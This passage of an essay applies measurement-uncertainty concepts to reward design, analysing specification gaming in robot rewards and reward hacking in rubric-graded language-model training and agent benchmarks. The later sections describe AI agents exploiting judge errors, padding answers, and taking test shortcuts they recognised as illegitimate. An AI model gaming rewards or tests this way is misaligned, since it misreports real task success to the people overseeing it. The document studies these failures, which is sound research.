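- Car C takes 30 minutes and brakes hard three times.

Suppose reasonable passengers consider one hard braking as bad as a delay of w minutes, where w is somewhere between 1 and 2. A's total is then 20 + 3w minutes, which is between 23 and 26, and B's is 24. The definitional uncertainty in "drives well" therefore leaves open whether A or B is better, and logging the brakes more precisely won't settle it. It doesn't affect the comparison between A and C, because both cars brake hard three times. The 3w terms cancel, and A is better by exactly 10 minutes whatever the value of w.

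Lazzati and Metelli offer a way to quantify this. They assume a single unknown reward, known only to lie within some set, but the calculation also works here. They judge feedback by its intended use and choose the answer with the smallest worst-case error. The cost of A minus the cost of B is 3w − 4, which ranges from −1 to 2 minutes. The safest answer is the midpoint, 0.5, with a worst-case error of 1.5 minutes. For A and C the worst-case error is zero. The same vague preferences are therefore enough to compare A with C, but not to choose between A and B.

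Metrologists disagree about whether "measurement uncertainty" should apply to quantities with several true values. The third edition calls uncertainty a parameter that describes the spread of attributed values. In 2025, JCGM presented a possible replacement, which calls uncertainty the "doubt about the value of the measurand" that is left once somebody has measured it. *Measurement uncertainty redefined* (Possolo, 2025) traces this wording to a guide Possolo wrote in 2015 for NIST, the US standards institute, and that guide drew on an earlier beginner's guide by Stephanie Bell.

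The problem is that "the value" implies there is only one. Walter Bich, who leads the JCGM group responsible for the GUM, defended the phrase at an online seminar in July 2025. In his slides, *Measurement uncertainty* (Bich, 2025), he points out that estimation theory, the mathematics behind much of data analysis, assumes a unique true value. When a phenomenon has no single value, Bich follows the GUM and takes the quantities that describe its distribution as the measurands. For the cars, these might be the average cost across a stated group of passengers and the spread of costs within that group, which each have one value.

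In *What is measurement uncertainty?* (*Metrologia*, December 2025), Mari, Brown and colleagues object that this gets the priorities backwards. They argue that most measurands in daily life have some definitional uncertainty, and that metrologists should develop tools to suit those measurands instead of reserving the concept of uncertainty for ideal cases. All of them belong to the group that writes the vocabulary, but the views in the paper are their own.

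They also dislike turning a mathematical entity into a state of mind, and wonder whether anyone wants an uncertainty budget that is a list of doubts, "perhaps to be analyzed by a psychologist". They agree that "parameter" is too narrow, and suggest replacing it with a "mathematical entity" that describes the same spread of values. Bich says the new definition would change nothing in laboratory practice, because laboratories would still express doubt through standard deviations and intervals.

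The dispute remains open. JCGM announced before the seminar that its two groups had reached a consensus on the new wording, but according to the minutes of its January 2026 meeting, the groups had been unable to agree. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM, 2025) reported that the seminar had more than 2,000 participants across three platforms. JCGM recorded in the minutes that about 450 people answered a poll. Two-thirds of them favoured the new definition, but half also said they needed more justification for it. The vocabulary group then kept the old definition in its third draft.

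Bich's approach would usefully require reward designers to say whose judgement counts and under what conditions. But after measuring the average passenger's cost and the spread among passengers, someone still has to decide how much weight to give each. The approach of Mari and colleagues fits the way designers already talk, and it would keep the vagueness visible as an uncertainty. On either approach, choosing between cars A and B requires deciding what "drives well" should mean.

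### Letting the judge define the measurand

A designer could try to avoid these problems by defining the measurand as "the score that judge J gives". Metrology has respectable precedents for this. A Rockwell C hardness value depends on the shape of the cone and the size of the load, so the procedure is part of what the value means.

Philosophers call the general idea operationalism. The physicist Percy Bridgman proposed a strong version in 1927, in which a concept is nothing more than a set of operations. Length measured with rulers and length measured by timing light pulses would then be two different quantities. Bich examines operationalism's influence on metrology in a separate historical survey, and argues that a misconception of Bridgman's views conflicts with the probability theory that metrologists need.

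If J's score is the measurand, most of the definitional uncertainty disappears, but some ordinary measurement error remains. For example, J may give different scores on different runs, so the designer has to say whether the measurand is one score or the average of many. The designer also has to fix J's version and instructions. But if an answer tricks J into awarding full marks, that score is correct by definition.

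The Stanford Encyclopedia lists this automatic reliability among the problems that turned most philosophers away from operationalism. Realists, who think measurement estimates something that exists independently of the method, add that operationalists can't easily explain how a new instrument could be more accurate than an old one. A designer who replaces J with a better judge would have the same difficulty explaining the improvement, because under the strict definition the new judge measures something else.

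So the definition mostly renames the problem, from how accurately J measures helpfulness to whether J's score is worth pursuing. The new name is still somewhat useful because it separates the score's stability, which repeating J's judgements can show, from its importance, which only outside evidence can show. Engineers have such evidence for Rockwell hardness, which helps them predict strength and wear.

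Social scientists have studied the question of outside evidence under the name "construct validity". A construct is an abstract representation of something nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety or reading ability. Researchers test whether different methods meant to measure the construct agree, and whether the scores relate to other things as theory predicts. Under Borsboom's stricter criterion, a test is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the test's outcomes. A camera aimed at a gripper can meet this criterion if the grasp is what changes the picture. It is debatable whether helpfulness is a single attribute that could cause differences in scores.

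Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, apply construct validity to computer systems that score people for things like teacher effectiveness or the risk of reoffending. They argue that many harms come from a mismatch between the construct and the way a system puts it into numbers. They break validity down into several parts, and some of these translate easily into checks on a judge model:

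- Convergent validity: do J's scores agree with other measures of helpfulness, such as whether users solved their problem?
- Discriminant validity: do the scores stay the same when something irrelevant changes, such as the length of an answer that gains no content?
- Consequential validity: what happens when people use the scores?

The last of these has no clear counterpart in metrologists' vocabulary. It seems especially important for rewards, because the scores are mainly used to change the system that J is scoring.

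These validation checks can become a narrow technical exercise if researchers don't work out what they are trying to measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites the philosopher Anna Alexandrova, who complains that happiness researchers often avoid theorising about what happiness is and rely on the everyday beliefs of the people they survey. Similarly, a designer could show that two judge models agree but never say what either should be measuring.

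### From objectives to variables

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, August 2026) offers a procedure for turning a vague objective into a reward. The designer first lists everything they want from the task, then asks why each item matters, repeating the question until the answers seem fundamental. For example, avoiding traffic matters because it saves time, and avoiding tolls matters because it saves money.

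The designer then looks for measurable "outcome variables" to stand in for each fundamental objective. Trip time in seconds is an easy one. For "minimize collisions", Shi and Knox suggest peak acceleration or jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. This is a weaker stand-in, because an emergency stop that prevents a collision raises both. For passenger discomfort they suggest a number for passenger satisfaction, but that is another construct the designer has to measure.

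The next step removes redundant variables. The designer draws a graph of which variables cause which others and assigns each one a measurement cost. A variable counts as covered if the designer measures it, or if it has direct causes in the graph and all of them are covered. If trip time and jerk are the only causes of satisfaction, measuring those two makes a passenger survey unnecessary. Shi and Knox prove that a standard algorithm for network flows finds the set with the lowest total cost that covers everything the designer cares about. The proof takes the graph as given, so if a bad smell in the car also affects satisfaction but the graph lacks that arrow, the reward will leave out the smell's effect. Leaving temperature out of the budget for a steel rod is the same kind of mistake.

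Finally, the reward becomes a weighted sum of the chosen variables, and the designer finds the weights by asking someone to compare invented trips. In the car example, if the person prefers B to A, then 3w is greater than 4, which narrows the range for the exchange rate from 1–2 minutes to 1.33–2 minutes. Only the ratios of the weights matter, since doubling all the weights doubles every return and leaves the ranking unchanged. With n variables, the number of questions grows roughly as n times the logarithm of the precision required.

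In metrological terms, these answers reduce definitional uncertainty. They make "drives well" more specific, at least for the person who answers, but they don't improve any sensor. Another passenger might define "drives well" differently.

Shi and Knox assume that every fundamental objective has measurable stand-ins, and advise designers to consider redefining an objective that has none. Redefining the objective may be sensible, but it changes the measurand to fit what can be measured. Shi and Knox recognise that a policy might game the stand-ins, and recommend choosing a set so diverse that gaming them all together would require roughly the behaviour the designer wanted. They present no experiments, so how often designers can find such a set is still unknown.

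They also list as an advantage that the method never repeats a question, which prevents contradictory answers. A metrologist would want some repeats, to see how much the answers scatter. Suppose the right exchange rate is 1.2 minutes and each question splits the remaining range in half. The person is first asked whether the rate is above or below 1.5 and mistakenly says "above". Every later answer is correct, so the range closes in on 1.5 from above. After ten questions the range is only a thousandth of a minute wide, but the estimate is 0.3 minutes too high.

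## Robot rewards: sensors, success detectors and what they miss

When a robot earns a high reward for bad work, it helps to ask whether the failure would persist with a perfect sensor, meaning one that reports the quantity specified in the written reward without error. If so, the designer specified the wrong quantity, and better cameras won't help. If not, the fault lies in the sensor, in an influence quantity, or in the procedure for using the sensor, such as where to put the camera. This test is not standard in metrology, but it follows from the distinction between the quantity someone measures and the quantity they intend to measure.

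### Two cases from 2017

Two well-known cases are history by now, but they show both answers clearly.

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. A reward for the finished stack alone taught the arm nothing, so the researchers used reward shaping, adding smaller rewards for parts of the task. The arm earned 0.125 when its fingers were close to the brick, 0.25 when the brick was at least 3 cm above the table, and 1 for a finished stack. The researchers reasoned that the brick could only be 3 cm above the table if the arm was holding it.

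While Popov and colleagues were still adjusting these rewards, the arm learned to flip the brick over. The program had calculated the grasping reward from what they call the wrong reference point on the brick. In *Specification gaming*, a DeepMind article on such cases, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) identify this point as the brick's underside, which faces upwards after a flip.

The program read the brick's position directly from the simulator, so sensor error did not cause the failure. The designers wanted to reward lifting but specified the wrong quantity, the height of one face. Krakovna and colleagues say a fuller description of the stack would also require the brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick.

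In another early version, the arm grasped the brick but never stacked it because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began, a gap that a perfect sensor would not have fixed either.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), on a joint project with DeepMind, reports the example of the gripper that hovered between the camera and the object. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the method. People watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and chose the clip with the better behaviour. A neural network learned to predict their choices using the Bradley-Terry model, and the network's output became the reward.

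A rater who knew the true positions of the gripper and the object would not have preferred the clips in which the gripper hovered, so a perfect sensor would have prevented this failure. The camera had no defect, but a flat image contains little information about depth, and the raters, who also count as part of the sensor, misjudged it. OpenAI kept the same goal and raters and solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to estimate. Changing the scene so that the existing picture contains the missing information is an alternative to buying another sensor.

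Christiano and colleagues anticipated some other limits of their raters. They let raters answer "can't tell" and discarded those comparisons. They also removed a penalty that the standard versions of their simulated tasks place on large torques, the turning forces in a robot's joints, because raters can't see torque in a video. This made the measurand fit the sensor, which was reasonable in a simulation. The owner of a real robot might still want to limit wear on the motors, and would need a different sensor to do so.

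### Rewards for driving

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues reviewed 19 publications that used reinforcement learning to train self-driving cars, mostly in simulation. They studied ten in depth, usually writing to the researchers for missing details.

They applied eight "sanity checks". Failing any of the first four shows a problem with the reward, while failing any of the others is only a warning. Two of the warnings concern outcomes that the reward leaves out or counts twice. The results of the other six checks are below.

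| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the reward include hints about how to drive, with no guarantee that they are harmless? | 13 of 19 included hints; of the 8 of these studied in depth, none discussed a guarantee |
| Does it rank drives as people would? | 7 of 9 ranked a drive that ends in a crash above staying parked |
| Does it tolerate too much risk? | 9 of 9 accepted more crashes than a drunk teenager would cause |
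| Do trained cars exploit loopholes? | No blatantly catastrophic cases |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | 8 of 8 who described their process |
| Is the published description incomplete? | 9 of 10 |

A designer can easily write a reward function that accidentally ranks crashing above staying parked. In the slide presentation *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox gives the example of a reward that adds one point for each stretch of progress and deducts one point for a crash. A car that covers four stretches and then crashes scores 3, while a parked car scores 0.

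The check on risk is more demanding. Suppose a successful trip scores 10, staying parked scores 0 and a crash scores −50. This ranks the three outcomes correctly. But if p is the probability of a successful trip, driving and staying parked are equally good when

10p − 50(1 − p) = 0,

which gives p = 5/6. The reward therefore favours driving as long as the car crashes on fewer than one trip in six. If the route is 10 km long and crashes happen halfway, that is one crash every 55 km.

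Knox and colleagues made the same calculation for nine published rewards and compared the results with US accident statistics. Even under the strictest reward, a car would still be acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from work on a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

A perfect sensor would not fix any of these flaws. Knox and colleagues found them by calculating the total rewards for imagined drives, without any sensor readings, and a car that detected every collision would receive the same totals. The flaws are also not cases of definitional uncertainty. Reasonable passengers can disagree about how many minutes of delay are as bad as one hard braking, but hardly any would accept a crash every 55 km.

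One defence of such lenient rewards is that a heavy penalty for crashing could teach an untrained policy never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start with a better policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves. Their reply also seems right in metrological terms, because it separates a temporary teaching aid from the measurement of good driving.

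### Tuning a reward until the robot behaves

In trial-and-error reward design, a designer writes a reward, trains a policy with it, watches its behavior, adjusts the reward and repeats. Knox reports that 92% of 24 surveyed experts had designed their most recent reward this way. Designers probably catch the most obvious loopholes with this method, which may be why Knox and colleagues saw no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers.

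Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, watched experts design rewards in a controlled study and found evidence of overfitting. A reward that works best with one combination of learning algorithm, settings and task can be worse than the alternatives with another combination. Similarly, a kitchen scale adjusted until one bag of flour reads a kilogram may be wrong for everything else.

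Booth and colleagues also found that experts typically judged how good each action was in each situation, although training increases the total reward over a whole attempt. In an example from Knox's slides, a robot on a grid earns 1 point for every step towards a goal and 0 for any other step. Each of these judgements is sensible, but together they let the robot collect points for ever by stepping away and back, the same loophole as in a plain bonus for getting near a block. Here, too, the failure would remain even if the robot's position sensor were perfect. A reward of −1 per step until the robot reaches the goal avoids the loophole, because the total is then the negative of the travel time.

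### Detectors that watch the robot

More recent robot rewards often come from vision-language models. The model receives a video and the instruction, and returns either a success-or-failure label or a progress score. The designer doesn't have to write a formula for "the cup is on the shelf", but depends on the model to recognise when it is.

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such detectors on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 sources. It reports balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures, so guessing scores 0.5. The best detector, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. None scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks, where success depends on close contact between small parts.

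One source contains 30 videos, all of failures, so every "success" verdict is a false positive. Gemini 3 Flash labeled 60% of them successes, OpenAI's GPT-4o 47%, and Google's Gemma-4-31B 27%. RoboReward-8B, a model built to supply robot rewards, labeled all of them successes. These rates are rough because the sample is small, and Gemini's rate was only 43% in a separate run. A low false positive rate can also be misleading. RoboFAC-7B caught all 30 failures, but on another source it rejected 28 of 30 successes.

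Navasardyan and colleagues read some of the errors and the accompanying reasoning, without a fixed protocol, and concluded that detectors tend to answer "success" when the evidence is ambiguous. A shared tendency is a systematic effect, so averaging several detectors should help little. A majority vote of the best three scored 0.78, against 0.76 for the best one alone.

One of the errors closely resembles the 2017 camera case. A robot was supposed to put grapes in a box, but its jaws never closed. In one camera view the grapes appeared to be between the jaws, while two other views showed them still on the table. The detector received all three views and classified the attempt as a success. The other two views contained the information missing from the first, so the fault was in how the detector combined the views.

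Extra camera views help some models. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) describes a reward model that classified finished attempts correctly 83.9% of the time with one view and 92.8% with several. According to the paper, older single-view models lose track of objects when something blocks the camera, for example when a robot's hand covers a block during stacking.

Researchers can also measure the camera's effect directly. *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a test in which two cameras viewed the same simulated attempts. Changing the camera changed the rewards from an existing model, ReWiND, by 18.5% and those from the researchers' own model by 3.2%. The robot's behavior was the same in both views, so camera position was purely an influence quantity. JCGM suggests essentially this method for finding a sensitivity coefficient by experiment.

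Lighting seems to matter less. *SkillWrapper* (2025) reports that lighting mostly did not affect a vision-language model's judgements, such as whether a robot was holding a sponge, except when heavy shadow fell on the objects. The test covered only two lighting conditions per robot. The wording of the instruction can also be an influence quantity. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that paraphrasing the instruction can change the reward for the same attempt.

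Newer detectors do very well on familiar robots. Chen (2026) trained *RoboJev*, an open model that reached 95.2% balanced accuracy on 268 attempts by a type of robot arm it had seen in training. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 93.3% on the same attempts with fewer images. But RoboJev's balanced accuracy fell to 78.2% on 459 attempts from laboratories and set-ups absent from the robot training data.

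RoboJev also outputs a probability of success, which is closer than a bare verdict to a measurement result with a stated uncertainty. These probabilities differed from the actual success rates by an average of about 3 percentage points on the familiar robot and about 15 in the new settings. The new settings were outside the range in which the detector had been checked, and both its verdicts and its stated uncertainty became unreliable there.

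Chen also had a person label 200 videos that robot hobbyists and researchers had shared online, and left 65 of them out of the accuracy figures because the outcome was ambiguous. The perfect-sensor question could help sort such videos. If the object is out of frame, another camera would show the outcome, but a half-folded shirt would stay ambiguous until somebody decided what "folded" means.

Detecting some failures may require a different kind of sensor. Four of FailBench's sources include force or sound recordings, which might show whether two parts made contact, but the detectors received only images and instructions.

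### The wrong drawer

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a failure that is harder to classify. They trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The reward came from Robometer, a learned model that scores eight video frames against an instruction.

Training raised the success rate from 17.2% to 27.4%, but it also raised the share of attempts in which the robot opened the upper drawer instead, from 14.1% to 25.0%. In Luo and colleagues' tests on a real arm, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% of attempts before training to 24.2% after it.

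Robometer's overall accuracy hid its difficulty in recognising wrong-drawer failures. Given a random success and a random failure, it scored the success higher about 85% of the time, because most failures made little progress and were easy to recognise. When the robot had opened the wrong drawer, this fell to 54%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. In another part of the study, Robometer's usual success threshold accepted 89% of wrong-drawer attempts but only 73% of real successes.

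Luo and colleagues effectively ran the perfect-sensor test by training other policies on the simulator's own record of the middle drawer. Success rose by 13.9 points, while wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.6 points, a change within the margin of error. The added wrong-drawer failures had largely disappeared, so the fault should lie in the sensor, the procedure or an influence quantity.

But the camera images do show which drawer opened. Perhaps Robometer is fairly good at measuring something else, such as how far any drawer has moved. The problem would then be a wrongly specified quantity, because even a perfect sensor for it would reward the wrong drawer. Anyone can read the Lego arm's code to see which quantity it uses, but nobody wrote down what Robometer measures, because that depends on what it learned. Robometer also has no clear internal boundary between the sensor and the procedure.

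The upper drawer's movement also fits the definition of an influence quantity, because it changes the score without moving the middle drawer. This description is probably the most useful because it points to a remedy. Luo and colleagues redrew the video frames so that every object not named in the instruction was in its original place, then had Robometer score them. Training on those scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9, about the same as training on the simulator's record. The remedy requires a scene that a computer can redraw, and it removes only the influence of objects that somebody thought to put back.

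| Case | Measurand | Procedure | Sensor | Influence quantity | Location of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped brick | Brick lifted off the table | Reward if a chosen point on the brick is at least 3 cm up | Simulator's exact record | None | Wrong quantity: height of the underside |
| Gripper in front of the object | Object grasped | People compare clips; a network learns their choices | Camera and raters | Gripper's position in the line of sight | Sensor and procedure: too little information about depth |
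| Driving rewards | Good driving at an acceptable risk | Usually a weighted sum of progress, collisions and other terms | Not involved in the review's calculations | None | Wrong quantity: badly chosen terms and weights |
| Grapes beside open jaws | Grapes put in the box | Detector judges images from three cameras | Cameras and detector | Camera angle | Procedure: how the detector combines conflicting views |
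| Wrong drawer | Middle drawer opened | Robometer scores eight frames against the instruction | Camera and Robometer | Movement of the upper drawer | Unclear: an influence quantity, or a wrong quantity that Robometer learned |

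## Language-model rewards: raters, judge models and tests

Robometer was hard to classify because it has no clear boundary between sensor and procedure. Most language-model rewards have the same problem, because the policy produces a text and the sensor is a person or program that judges it. Designers mainly use three instruments: a reward model trained on people's comparisons, a judge model that applies a rubric (a list of criteria for a good answer), and a verifier such as a set of unit tests.

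### How each instrument produces a number

To build a reward model, designers collect prompts, generate two answers to each, and train a neural network to predict which answer raters prefer. When a rater prefers answer A to answer B, training adjusts the network to reduce

loss = −ln[1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))],

where r_A and r_B are the network's scores. Suppose it scores A at 0.4 and B at 1.0, but the rater prefers A. The Bradley-Terry model turns those scores into a 35.4% chance that people choose A, so the loss is −ln 0.354 = 1.04. Training then raises A's score and lowers B's. After many such comparisons, the network scores new answers without a rater, and its scores become the reward.

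The raters are therefore the sensor while the network is learning, and the network replaces them afterwards. If raters overrate answers with a confident tone, the network will probably learn to do the same. It can also make its own errors on answers unlike any the raters saw.

A judge model needs no training on comparisons. It receives the prompt, the answer and the rubric, and decides whether the answer meets each criterion. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine these verdicts into a reward between 0 and 1. When all the weights are positive, as in their data, the formula is

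R = Σ wₖgₖ / Σ wₖ,

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and gₖ is 1 if the judge says the answer meets it and 0 if not. For a question about a child's fever, a rubric might give 5 points for saying when to call a doctor, 3 for warning against aspirin and 2 for recommending fluids. An answer that leaves out the aspirin warning scores 7/10 = 0.7. The rubric and the formula belong to the measurement procedure, and the judge is the sensor.

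In a simple set-up with unit tests, the reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. Suppose the task is to write a function that sorts lists, and the only test checks that it turns [3, 1, 2] into [1, 2, 3]. A function that always returns [1, 2, 3] will pass. More tests make this trick harder, but they don't help if the policy can edit the test file.

| Instrument | Measurand | Indication | Main influence quantities |
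|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | How good the answer is for the person who asked | A rater's choice, and later the network's score | Length, agreement with the user, tone, formatting, order in which raters see the answers |
| Judge model with a rubric | How good the answer is, as far as the rubric describes it | "Met" or "not met" for each criterion | Wording of the criteria, loosely related content, length |
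| Unit tests | Whether the program works on every input the user needs | Pass or fail | Whether the policy can see, guess or edit the tests |

Some of these influence quantities are easy to deal with. When Mahmoud and colleagues ask judges to compare two answers, they present each pair in both orders and average the scores. This cancels any constant preference for the first answer, much as comparing two gauges at the same temperature cancels the temperature effect they share.

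### Length

Length is harder to treat as an influence quantity, because an influence quantity by definition does not change the quantity being measured. Repeating a warning only makes an answer longer, but adding a needed warning also makes it better.

One way to separate these effects is to pad an answer without adding content, then ask raters to compare the two versions. If 60% preferred the padded version, the effect of length under the Bradley-Terry model would be ln(60/40) = 0.41, as large as the gap between the safe and dangerous doses in the earlier example. This would be an underestimate, because padding wastes the reader's time and so makes the answer slightly worse.

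Another way is to add length to the statistical model of raters' choices:

ln[q / (1 − q)] = (Q_A − Q_B) + β(L_A − L_B),

where q is the probability that raters choose A, the Qs are the qualities of the answers, the Ls are their lengths, and β is the effect of length alone. The difficulty is that nobody observes Q directly. If good answers tend to be longer because they cover more, some of their quality can end up in β, and a correction for length would then penalise thoroughness.

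Mahmoud and colleagues examined what the extra length contains. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to answer medical and science questions, and counted the factual claims in its answers at different stages of training. As answers to the same prompt grew longer and made more claims, they met more of the rubric criteria that require something to be present, but not more of those that require the judge to check correctness or that rule something out. The number of incorrect claims also rose. Pooling the data across prompts hides this pattern, because hard prompts produce both lower rubric scores and more errors.

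When a weak judge supplied the reward, medical answers became 4.1 times as long and science answers 2.4 times as long. With a stronger judge, they became 2.8 and 1.6 times as long. The starting model and prompts were the same for both judges, so the final answers in both subjects were about one and a half times as long with the weak judge as with the stronger one. That difference seems to come from the judge. The rest of the growth also occurred with the stronger judge, which made far fewer mistakes, so the rubric is a more likely cause of it than the judge's errors.

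Some of the extra length was useful. Judges who did not see the rubric used scales from 1 to 7 to compare the model's medical answers before and after it was trained with the stronger judge. They scored the trained model 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

However, these judges had instructions to score conciseness and to rank a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This seems sensible for medical advice, but it is a decision about the measurand. Someone who wanted an exhaustive list of possible diagnoses might write different instructions and get a different estimate of how much of the length was unnecessary.

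### Agreement with the user

A user's opinions raise the same difficulty. If someone says they are vegetarian and asks for a recipe, a good answer gives a vegetarian one. But if someone says the Moon landings were faked and asks when the first one happened, a good answer gives the date without agreeing that it was faked.

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, describes sycophancy as agreement with a user's premises or preferences despite contrary evidence. Where evidence settles a question, the user's opinion doesn't change which answer is correct, so if it affects the score, it is an influence quantity. In the recipe example, the user's preference is part of the measurand's specification, like the words "at 20 °C" in the definition of the rod's length. Contested political questions can fall between these cases, and the designer has to decide how to treat them.

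Agreement is easier to isolate than length because the user's opinion is in the prompt, so a researcher can change it without changing either answer. Suppose raters prefer a correct answer to a wrong one 80% of the time when the user states no opinion, but only 60% of the time when the user has endorsed the wrong one. The difference in scores falls from ln(80/20) = 1.39 to ln(60/40) = 0.41, so agreeing with the user raises the wrong answer's score by 0.98 relative to the correct answer's.

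Those percentages are invented, and there is no standard figure to replace them. Ulurmak and Kurban report that sycophancy varies with the task, the preference data and the training set-up, and they do not pool results from studies with incompatible methods. A designer who wants a figure for an uncertainty budget will probably have to run the experiment with their own raters or reward model.

### When the judge is wrong and when the rubric is

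The perfect-sensor question from the robot cases also applies to rubrics. When a judge rewards a bad answer, the rubric is at fault if a judge that applied every criterion correctly would still reward it, and otherwise the judge is at fault. Mahmoud and colleagues designed their study to separate these two failures.

During training, a single judge model, called the training verifier, supplied the reward. The weak verifier was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, both from OpenAI. A panel of three more advanced models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the same answers with the same rubrics and grading instructions. In the panel's reward, an answer gets credit for a criterion only if all three judges agree. Only the judges differ, so any gap between the two rewards comes from them.

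With the weak verifier, the training reward rose sharply, while the panel's reward rose much less and then levelled off. With the strong verifier, the two rewards stayed close.

Mahmoud and colleagues also calculated an "exploitation rate". Every 25 training steps, they listed the criteria the policy had newly gained credit for and found the share, by weight, that all three panel judges rejected.

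| | Weak verifier: medical | Weak verifier: science | Strong verifier: medical | Strong verifier: science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with panel majority before training | 82.9% | 75.8% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| Judgements that wrongly gave credit before training | 10.3% | 19.8% | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Exploitation rate during training | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |
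| Change in overall quality, judged without the rubric (7-point scale) | −2.26 | −1.65 | −0.95 | −0.31 |

The exploitation rate may include chance errors by the verifier. Such an error can switch a criterion from "not met" to "met", so newly credited criteria will contain more errors than a random sample of criteria. The rate can also rise when real improvement slows, because chance errors then make up more of the new credits. But chance errors alone would not explain why the training reward kept rising after the panel's reward had stopped.

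Scores on HealthBench, an outside benchmark that grades medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, support the same reading. The policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of its gain. The policy trained with the strong verifier reached about 0.319 and stayed near that level.

The researchers used language models to describe 53,447 wrongly credited criteria and sort them by type. In 36.0% of cases, the answer met only part of a multi-part criterion. In 34.6%, the verifier gave credit for something the answer did not state. In the remaining 29.4%, it accepted a related idea or a general match in topic when the criterion required something specific.

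These proportions were nearly the same for both verifiers and barely changed during training, although the weak verifier made about seven times as many errors. The grading instructions correctly said to fail an answer if any required part was missing, but the judges didn't follow this rule.

The panel's reliability as a reference is less clear. On a separate set of answers graded by medical and science experts, the panel's members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100 on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising passes and failures. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and 80.1, so it matched the experts about as well as the panel's members did. When it disagrees with the panel, the panel may be wrong. GPT-4o-mini was clearly worse, at 76.3 and 74.5. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that the panel may share some of the verifiers' errors, and they trained only once in each configuration.

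They also found a warning sign that needs no panel. It is the gap between how likely the policy is to write certain answers when given only the prompt and how likely it is when also given the rubric. The gap narrows as the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. In all four main runs, the narrowing peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward. This was useful under the weak verifier, where the training reward kept rising and so never indicated when to stop.

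The rubrics remained flawed even with the strong verifier. A panel compared the original model with one trained on medical questions using that verifier. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same judges preferred the original model on 78.4%, so the disagreement comes from what they were asked to judge.

The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that required something to be present, such as a mention of a drug, a disclaimer or headings. Criteria that required correctness to be checked or something to be absent carried 8.6%. It is much easier to list what a good answer should contain than every way it could mislead someone. During training, the share of presence criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the others they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

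So the stronger verifier more than halved the loss of quality in both subjects, but the original models still did better. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest changing the rubric's weights, adding criteria for specific faults, or updating the rubric as the policy changes. They did not test a better rubric, so the link between the rubrics' omissions and the drop in quality is so far only a correlation.

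### Passing tests without solving the task

Tests don't involve interpreting prose, so they avoid many of a judge's errors. But they can omit requirements as easily as a rubric can, and an agent may be able to read them.

In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) had seven AI agents build models that predict a value from a table of numbers. Each agent repeatedly edited its code and scored it on a public test set. The researchers then scored the final code on hidden data. Each task contained a shortcut that raised the public score but was useless on the hidden data.

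In one task, for example, the same users or devices appeared in both the training data and the public test, so an agent could look up a user's past values and copy their average instead of learning a general rule. This did not work on the hidden data, which contained only new users.

Two language-model judges classified an average of 57.1% of runs as reward hacking across the three tasks. The rate was 82.5% on the task with repeated users, 72.5% on the one where the test data contained near-copies of training examples, and 16.3% on the one where the labels were coin flips, so there was nothing to learn. On tasks measured by accuracy, the median hacked run scored 25 percentage points lower on the hidden data than on the public test, compared with half a point for the other runs.

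Averaging a known user's past values is a sensible method if the model will only ever serve existing users. In half of the runs, the instructions only asked for a high public score, so one could argue that the agent did as it was told. But vague instructions explain only part of the result. In the other half of the runs, the instructions included a rule warning against such shortcuts, which reduced the average hacking rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. For GPT-5.4 the rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%, while for DeepSeek V4 Pro it rose from 51.1% to 59.4%. Six of the seven agents also showed in at least 88% of their hacked runs that they recognised the problem, for example by naming the shortcut.

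In another case, they seem to explain nearly everything. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told GPT-6 Astra that a chess game would test its own ability. The model used a chess program in all 20 attempts. Hoang then added a paragraph defining "your own ability" as what the model could work out for itself, and it used the program in none of 5 attempts. Five attempts is a small sample, but this looks like definitional uncertainty that the added paragraph removed.

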